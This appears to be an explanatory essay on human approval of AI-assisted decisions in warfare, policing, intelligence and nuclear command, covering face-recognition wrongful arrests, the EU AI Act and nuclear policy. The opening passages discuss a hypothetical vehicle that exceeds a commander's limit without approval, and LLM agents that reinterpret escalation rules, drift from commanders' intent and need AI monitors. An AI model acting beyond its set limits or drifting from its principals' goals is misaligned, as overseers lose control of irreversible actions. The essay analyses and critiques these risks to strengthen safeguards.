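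Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their own version with an invented rescue. A soldier needs surgery, and enemy air defences keep helicopters away, so the commander sends the soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle's software offers three routes. The commander picks the partly covered one and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed, to report if the risk of detection rises above normal limits, and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey.

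On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down. This adds 2% to 3%, so the vehicle only reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to message the commander but has no connection, so it takes the detour without waiting for a reply. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves. The paper presents this as the initiative one would want from a good human subordinate.

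For a rescue, that seems right. The soldier might have died while the vehicle waited, and the detour put few other people at risk. But the commander's limit applied only while the radio worked. A weapon following the same rule could pursue a rocket launcher beyond the approved area because the commander wanted the launcher destroyed, and approval afterwards could not undo the strike. Hepworth and colleagues recommend their approach for all military AI, including autonomous weapons, but their example leaves out the hardest cases.

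In a version for weapons, the machine could exceed some limits, such as the arrival time, to achieve the commander's purpose. It would have to stay within others whatever the purpose, such as those on the area, the kind of target and the presence of civilians, and stop if it could not request human approval to exceed them.

### Agents that act before anyone approves

Hepworth and colleagues envisage that a machine given a mission can also divide it into parts and pass them to other machines. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that such delegation can make human approval meaningless even if a person approves every strike. (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) The argument concerns agents that are built on large language models and combine sensor data, analyse intelligence or manage a battle.

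Suppose a commander thinks a hostage is in one of several trucks and tells an AI agent to find out which. Older software could look only for things someone had programmed it to find. The agent can plan a search, send a drone for a closer view, and compare images from three cameras that each show a scrap of blue like the hostage's clothes. It then reports which truck is most likely to hold the hostage.

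Davidovic holds that the features that make such an agent useful also transfer decisions to it. The agent's software determines when to gather more evidence and when to consult a person. Even if the agent is instructed to consult someone in doubtful cases, a language model still interprets which cases are doubtful. The agent breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as conditions change, so it can drift from what the commander meant. Its stored record of past missions can also change its standards. For example, if tree shade once made an enemy vehicle look a different colour, the agent may accept a weaker match the next time.

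Davidovic's deliberately modest test is that human judgment must form part of the ordinary explanation of why a strike happened. A police officer might tell a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leave out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. If the prosecutor then brings the charge, the ordinary explanation of why an innocent person was in court is the officer's omission, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. On this view, a commander who approves a target from evidence that an AI agent selected is in the prosecutor's position.

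Davidovic rejects the reply that people exercised judgment earlier, when they built and tested the agent, because an agent that keeps revising its plan takes the outcome too far from anything its developers or commanders intended. The agent also works too fast for people to supervise it directly. A second AI would have to monitor it, and people would then be judging whether the monitor performs well instead of whether the truck is a lawful target.

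The argument is strong where an agent is the commander's only source, but it goes too far when applied to every strike an agent helps prepare. In a criminal case, a prosecutor can demand the rest of the file and a defence lawyer will produce the video. Nobody represents the people in the truck, so a headquarters has to arrange its own challenge, for instance by having an analyst search for contrary evidence without using the agent. If the analyst finds some and the commander refuses the strike, human judgment clearly helps explain the result. It also helps explain the result when a commander approves a strike but would have refused it had the casualty estimate been higher, although this explanation is weaker if the agent produced the estimate.

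Davidovic does not measure how armed forces use these agents either, and acknowledges that it is unclear how far such use has gone. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and a doctrine that lets AI initiate actions would suit such agents well.

Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and instead recommends safeguards that no language model interprets and better testing, including tests of people and agents together. An authority gate written in ordinary code is one such safeguard. Designers could add similar fixed rules earlier in the process, such as one that sends every conflict between two sensors to an analyst. Davidovic also wants governments to stop relying on human approval where it cannot work, because this reliance distracts them from other protections.

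### Which targets could a commander approve in advance?

The law requires an attack to be called off when the facts change in certain ways. Advance approval can satisfy this duty only if the commander can list the changes that would trigger it and a person or sensor can detect them in time. The table applies this test to typical cases, and its answers are judgments, not statements of law.

| Target | What may change after approval | Could advance approval be enough? |
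|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | Very little in the seconds available, though the radar may have misidentified an aircraft | Yes, if the crew keeps track of friendly and civil flights |
| Warship on the open sea | Its position and the vessels near it | Probably, for a short period, if the sensors can tell ships apart |
| Radar station in a desert | Somebody may be sheltering there | Probably, with a recent image |
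| Rocket launcher on a lorry | Its surroundings, from one minute to the next | Only in empty country |
| Shed beside a railway | Its contents and who is nearby | No, somebody must check again before the strike |
| Person suspected of being a fighter | They may surrender or be wounded, or may never have been a fighter | No |

In these cases, distance from civilians matters more than how advanced the software is. A simple sensor can follow a warship on an empty sea, but even a very good one may be unable to detect whether a wounded man is trying to surrender.

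The time between approval and attack also matters. Suppose that each hour, 1% of approved targets change in a way that ought to stop the strike, perhaps because a family takes shelter there. If staff approved 1,000 targets twelve hours before the attack, about 114 would have changed by then, compared with ten if they approved them one hour before. The 1% is invented, and the rate could be much higher in a town that people are fleeing, but any steady rate of change makes older approvals less reliable.

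For planned strikes, a force could therefore do the long review in advance and have a person look at a fresh image just before each attack, with the power to cancel. At two minutes each, the final checks for 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours of work, which three people could complete in one 12-hour shift each. The fresh image would show a bus parked outside the shed but not a family already indoors, so the earlier review would still have to establish who uses the building.

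That leaves urgent targets among civilians, such as a launcher in a village that is about to fire on a town. A limit written that morning cannot reflect who is in the street now, so a nearby officer who has delegated authority and can see the launcher is best placed to judge. If no such officer is available, the commander has to decide before the mission whether the weapon should hold its fire when it loses contact. A commander who chooses to have it hold fire has to accept the risk to the town.

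## How does human authorisation work in policing, intelligence and nuclear command?

Detectives usually have days or weeks to check a computer's suggestion before they arrest anyone, and a person they wrongly arrest can go to court. These are much better conditions for human judgment than a commander has when a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town. Even so, police in the United States have arrested at least 15 people after false matches by face-recognition software. In nuclear command the conditions are far worse, because a leader may have only minutes to decide and nobody can undo the result.

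### Two people to confirm a match

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Awareness offers modest protection, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine had just been told which other instruments to check.

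A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, which usually means comparing a face on camera with a database of photographs. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The check may be less demanding than it sounds. *Recital 73*, an explanatory note to the act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), allows the two people to include the system's operator and to work for the same organisation. It may be enough for the system's log to record that each of them verified the match. Two colleagues could therefore look at the same pair of photographs and both click "confirm". They would tend to make the same mistake, because the software picked the face for its resemblance to the suspect and both would be judging only that resemblance.

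The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A government could therefore exempt its police from a requirement that still applies to a private company using similar software, although a false match by the police is more likely to lead to someone being detained.

With some exceptions, police would still need authorisation for a targeted search of recorded footage, either in advance or within 48 hours, according to the summary of the European Commission's *Article 26*. myctrl.tools' *Article 26(10)* also forbids police to take a decision that harms someone's legal position "based solely on the output" of the identification system. The European Commission's *Recital 35* sets the same limit for live identification. But an officer who compares the two photographs and agrees with the software could argue that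 the decision is no longer based "solely" on its output.

The act excludes military, defence and national security uses. According to *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this is because international law is the better framework for military AI and national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The exclusion depends on how an organisation uses a system. The act covers an army's face-recognition software when detectives borrow it to look for a burglar, but not police software that an intelligence service borrows for national security. National security and public security are hard to separate in practice, according to Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars. A search for a suspected bomber at a railway station could plausibly be either.

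Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set a start date of 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk systems that includes biometric identification. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets a deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI components of the EU's large shared databases, such as those for visas and borders. The two-person rule may therefore not protect a traveller whom one of these systems misidentifies in 2029.

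### Arrests after a false match

The best-documented failures come from the United States. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, list 14 people whom police wrongly arrested after a false match. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several of the 14. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reported 15 known cases in June. The table lists five of these cases and a Kentucky case described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

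| Person arrested | Place and year | What counted against the match |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | DNA and fingerprint tests, whose results police did not wait for |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | Tattoos covering both arms |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant |
| Robert Dillon | Florida, 2024 | He lived more than 300 miles away, and number-plate cameras had not recorded his car near the scene |
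| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Kentucky, 2024 | He was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |

Most of these details come from the people arrested and their lawyers, and courts have not tested all of them. The list cannot show how often face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest, because nobody has counted all the searches or the false matches that officers discarded. The list probably omits some cases, since a defendant may never learn that software was involved.

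Little of this evidence required technical knowledge. Any officer could notice that Woodruff was pregnant or ask where Dillon had been. The officers seem to have stopped looking for reasons to doubt the match.

Many police forces already had a rule against this. According to Osorio's complaint, the policy in Florence, Kentucky, allows officers to use a match as an investigative lead but not to establish identity. Osorio accuses a detective of relying on one anyway. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that the detective did not, at that stage, have qualified immunity, which protects American officials from many lawsuits. The ruling does not decide whether Osorio's account is true.

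Other lawsuits also concern how police act on facial recognition matches. Angela Lipps, whom US marshals arrested at gunpoint in Tennessee, is seeking $10 million from the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026). Her complaint alleges that police treated a match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). In Reno, Nevada, police relied on a match from a private security system. Burt (*Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, 2026) reports that the department's liability depends on how it trained its officers.

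Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay $200,000 to Randal Reid, who spent nearly a week in jail. Such payments compensate victims but don't give detectives guidance on avoiding the same mistake.

Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police arrested in 2020, went further. Officers there may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has a similar rule in state law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using the technology at all. Detroit's rule is better than a general instruction not to rely on software alone, because it specifies that adding a photo line-up, the evidence officers have most often mistaken for confirmation, is not enough.

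### How a lead becomes proof

Face-recognition software searches a database for faces that resemble the one in a picture. To take invented figures, suppose that police search ten million photographs and the software wrongly matches one stranger in a million. It would return about ten innocent people. If it also finds the culprit, about one match in 11 is right, and if he is not in the database, all of them are wrong. A match from a large database is therefore weak evidence even when the software rarely confuses any two people.

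An officer may then put the software's best match in a line-up with photographs of other people, called fillers, who usually look less like the suspect. A witness asked to pick the culprit will naturally choose the closest likeness. This appears to confirm the match, but the software had selected that person for the same likeness. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. In other cases, the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of the two photographs.

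Warnings can also disappear as a match passes from one person to the next. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated account holders at Maryland banks and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed a security-camera picture to a list of police and private investigators. One member ran it through face-recognition software and replied with the name and photograph of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland.

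The investigator told police in Montgomery County that software had identified Williams, but did not say who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, who was a suspect in the Montgomery case. One search by an unnamed person had made Williams look like a known suspect in several investigations. A shared military map can mislead in much the same way when several units repeat one sighting.

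The detectives compared the photographs and thought the two women looked alike. They did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma, and they did not investigate another name on a fraudulent cheque. According to the ACLU, they also did not tell the court about the face-recognition search when they applied for a warrant. Williams spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges, and she lost her job.

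A warrant is supposed to work as an authority gate because police must persuade a judge, who can refuse. But the judge can weigh only what is in the application, and Dillon's lawsuit alleges that police left out relevant evidence. According to the ACLU, they did not tell the court that an employee had described the suspect as a regular customer at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, while Dillon lived five hours away and said he had never been to the town. If so, the judge could not take that evidence into account, just as a commander who sees only a score and a summary cannot weigh what they omit.

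To prevent this, the application could include the original image, the number of candidates the software returned, and the name of whoever ran the search. Police would also need evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as a phone's location, a fingerprint or a work schedule. This could show that the software was wrong, whereas another look at the face adds little.

### How warnings reach a leader

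A false match in policing usually leads to one arrest, while a mistake in intelligence work can contribute to a war. The mistaken intelligence normally passes through several people before it reaches a leader.

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) describes three levels at which AI could enter this process. At the lowest, software detects enemy vehicles in images, a task junior staff would otherwise do. In the middle, it finds patterns in movements or communications, as trained analysts do. At the top, it draws up likely scenarios and perhaps recommends a response, a task for senior analysts. Civilian leaders then usually decide, with advice from military, intelligence and legal staff.

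People at each level can leave out the uncertainty when they report a judgment to the next. Suppose software is 80% confident that vehicles near a border are rocket launchers. An analyst thinks that if they are, there is an 80% chance that a whole brigade has moved forward. A senior analyst thinks that if it has, there is an 80% chance that the enemy plans to attack. The chance that all three judgments are right is only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). But if each person passes on the conclusion without the percentage, the leader hears that an attack is likely and may take that to mean 80% or more.

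Assaad and Williams (2026) write in *Technology and tactics* that, as far as they know, AI affects decisions about going to war only indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. They do not expect a leader to declare war because a machine recommended it. They are more concerned about AI's subtle influence on the people involved, which is harder to trace.

They illustrate this with an imaginary system. One set of models watches sensors for departures from peacetime conditions, such as missile launches or heavy traffic on strategic routes. Another looks for anything unusual in intelligence, news reports and transcripts. Their combined threat analysis goes to both the leader and a third set of models, which proposes strategies. If a sensor model mistook an exercise for an invasion, the mistake would affect both the threat analysis and the proposed strategy, which would then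 appear to support each other.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, expect leaders to defer to such systems also because language models write as if they had weighed the evidence. An official may therefore mistake their output for a reasoned and even ethical judgment. Erskine and Miller hold that the models only imitate judgment. Their warning would apply even to a system with excellent judgment, because it could still misread an enemy's intentions and the leader would still have to decide how far to trust it.

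A leader may also receive conflicting advice. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often guard their independence, and Erskine and Miller expect them to develop their own AI systems. A president could then face several AI-assisted assessments during a crisis. Conflicting assessments would be confusing, but the president could at least see that the matter was uncertain. It might be more dangerous if all 18 bought the same model and made the same mistake, because the president could take their agreement for independent confirmation.

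These papers mostly reason about what could happen rather than measure how leaders behave. Erskine and Miller call their forecast speculative, although they describe a more direct role for AI in these decisions as "imminent and inevitable". The widespread use of AI elsewhere makes such a role likely, but governments can still decide which reports may contain machine analysis and how to label it. Erskine and Miller also report a more hopeful argument, that AI could help commanders compare options and make up for exhaustion.

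### Too many people to blame

Even when a leader formally decides on war, many others may have influenced the decision. Müller and colleagues divide the people around an AI system into developers, who build it, integrators, who fit it into an organisation, and users. They think public debate neglects the integrators. These are the engineers, lawyers and project managers who make sure, for example, that developers know what the system is for and that users understand what it displays. If a minister receives a threat score without an explanation, the developers may have documented the score correctly and the minister may have read it correctly, but nobody made sure that the developers' explanation reached the minister.

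It may be impossible to establish afterwards that an AI system was wrong. Müller and colleagues contrast this with military codes, where the failure eventually becomes clear if an enemy breaks the code and acts on a message. But if a state attacks first because software classified troop movements as preparation for an invasion, nobody can find out whether the other side would have invaded.

This is true of the prediction but not of all the evidence behind it. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, inspectors could establish that the country did not have the stockpiles of banned weapons Western governments had described. A later inquiry could check whether the vehicles near the border were rocket launchers, provided the government had kept the images and the model's output.

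The Iraq case also shows that mistaken intelligence can contribute to a war without modern AI. British investigators could at least read minutes and memos to see who had claimed what. Erskine and Miller describe a paper in which Logan warns that AI could replace some of these documented steps with uncertainty. She suggests borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, which can be used to assign accountability even when internal records are missing. Her proposal does not rely on making the models transparent.

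### The 2024 American framework

In October 2024, the Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless readers were clearly warned of this. It also prohibited them from using AI to make the final determination of a person's immigration status or removing the human from the loop in the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons.

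The rule on intelligence allowed an agency to send a president a report written entirely by a machine, as long as it was labelled as such. A label would have helped in the example of the troops near the border, because the president could have asked what a person had checked. But the word "solely" causes the same difficulty here as in the EU's act, because an analyst who added a paragraph to a machine's report could argue that it no longer needed the label.

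The framework is also weak evidence of what agencies must do now. It came from a memorandum that the White House issued under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and told officials to review the measures taken under it, with a view to suspending, revising or rescinding those that conflicted with his own policy.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

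Governments agree more readily about the use of AI in nuclear command than about any other military use of it. Erskine and Miller find very little inclination anywhere to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The public statement by China and the United States matters because neither government had to make it. But it is not a treaty, does not define "human control", and gives neither side a way to check the other's systems. It did not include Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both countries could keep to it while using AI to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response.

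The US Defense Department's 2024 guidance on nuclear planning, which Erskine and Miller quote, commits the department to keeping a person involved in everything "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends this commitment to warnings and intelligence. The *Blueprint for Action*, a non-binding document from a 2024 summit in Seoul, contains a similar commitment and has the support of 61 states. Neither text specifies how much a person must do, so having an officer glance at an alert before forwarding it might be enough.

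Congress put part of this policy into law in December 2024. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Under this principle, someone must act to carry out a launch order, so a launch cannot go ahead merely because nobody objected.

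The section is a statement of policy, with no penalty or inspection. The safeguard it names comes after the president has decided, so it does not help the president decide well. The Senate committee's proposal to bar AI from deciding to launch would be firmer, but would leave the same problem. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, so the person authorising a launch could be frightened and relying on a warning that nobody has had time to check.

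### The false alarm of 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, is the usual example of a person who resisted such a warning. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more.

Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it to his superiors, who could pass it up to the country's leaders. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, ground radar had not detected any, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. He was not certain, and had to wait several minutes to learn he was right. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

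Petrov followed the rule against treating a system as an oracle. He weighed its output against a second source and against what he knew about how a war would probably start. But his case is poor evidence that people can be relied on to catch false alarms. No American attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would also have been right every time. An officer who tossed a coin would have had an even chance of making the same correct call.

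Even good officers might not be enough. If each had a 90% chance of recognising a false alarm, the chance of ten separate false alarms all being recognised would be only about 35% (0.9^10). Petrov's reasoning could also have failed in a real attack. An enemy might first fire only a few missiles to destroy the command centres, and an officer who expected hundreds would dismiss the warning.

Petrov's superiors might have rejected the alarm even if he had passed it on as genuine, so nobody can know whether he prevented a war. But he seems to have had useful information, because he could see how many missiles the system had reported and compare its warning with the radar. The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado had no such independent check. A modern system might combine satellite and radar data into one score, which would probably be more accurate than the 1983 satellites but could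 also hide the disagreement that gave Petrov a reason to doubt.

Petrov's distrust also came partly from the system being new. If a system had worked reliably for 20 years, an officer would have much less reason to doubt a warning and might believe its first serious false alarm.

### Time, reversal and appeal

The table compares these settings with a planned air strike. The times are rough.

| Decision | Time to check | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Can the affected person appeal? |
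|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest after a face match | Often days or months | Partly, through release and compensation | Yes, but usually from jail or on bail |
| Refusal at a border | Minutes at a checkpoint, longer for a visa | Often, unless the person comes to harm after being turned back | Often, though sometimes only from abroad |
| Planned air strike | Hours to weeks | No, if it kills someone | No |
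| Decision to go to war | Days to months, or much less under attack | Leaders can stop the war but not reverse the deaths | No |
| Nuclear launch after a warning | Minutes | No | No |

Time alone does not ensure a careful decision. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, about 17 months after the last of the frauds, but no detective had established where she was when they took place. A rule requiring officers to check a suspect's alibi would have been more useful in her case than more time.

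An appeal can free someone who is wrongly in jail, though only after some of the harm has occurred. It also exposes mistakes that an organisation might otherwise never notice. Lawyers and reporters know about the false matches because the people arrested could say where they had been, get a lawyer and obtain the police file. Someone whom software wrongly marks as a fighter may die without knowing there is a file on them.

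Armed forces and intelligence agencies therefore have to arrange the challenge themselves before they act. The person making it needs the original data and enough rank to delay the decision. Most planned strikes and most decisions about war leave time for this.

In a nuclear crisis, leaders may not have enough time to deliberate. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detection, assessment and communication use up much of that. A country can gain time by keeping some weapons where an enemy cannot destroy them, such as on submarines, so that its leaders can wait to see whether a warning is real. Erskine and Miller point out that AI could weaken this protection by helping an enemy find submarines and track mobile missiles. Even the fear of losing these weapons could push a leader to launch sooner, and a promise that a human will decide does not give that leader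 more time.
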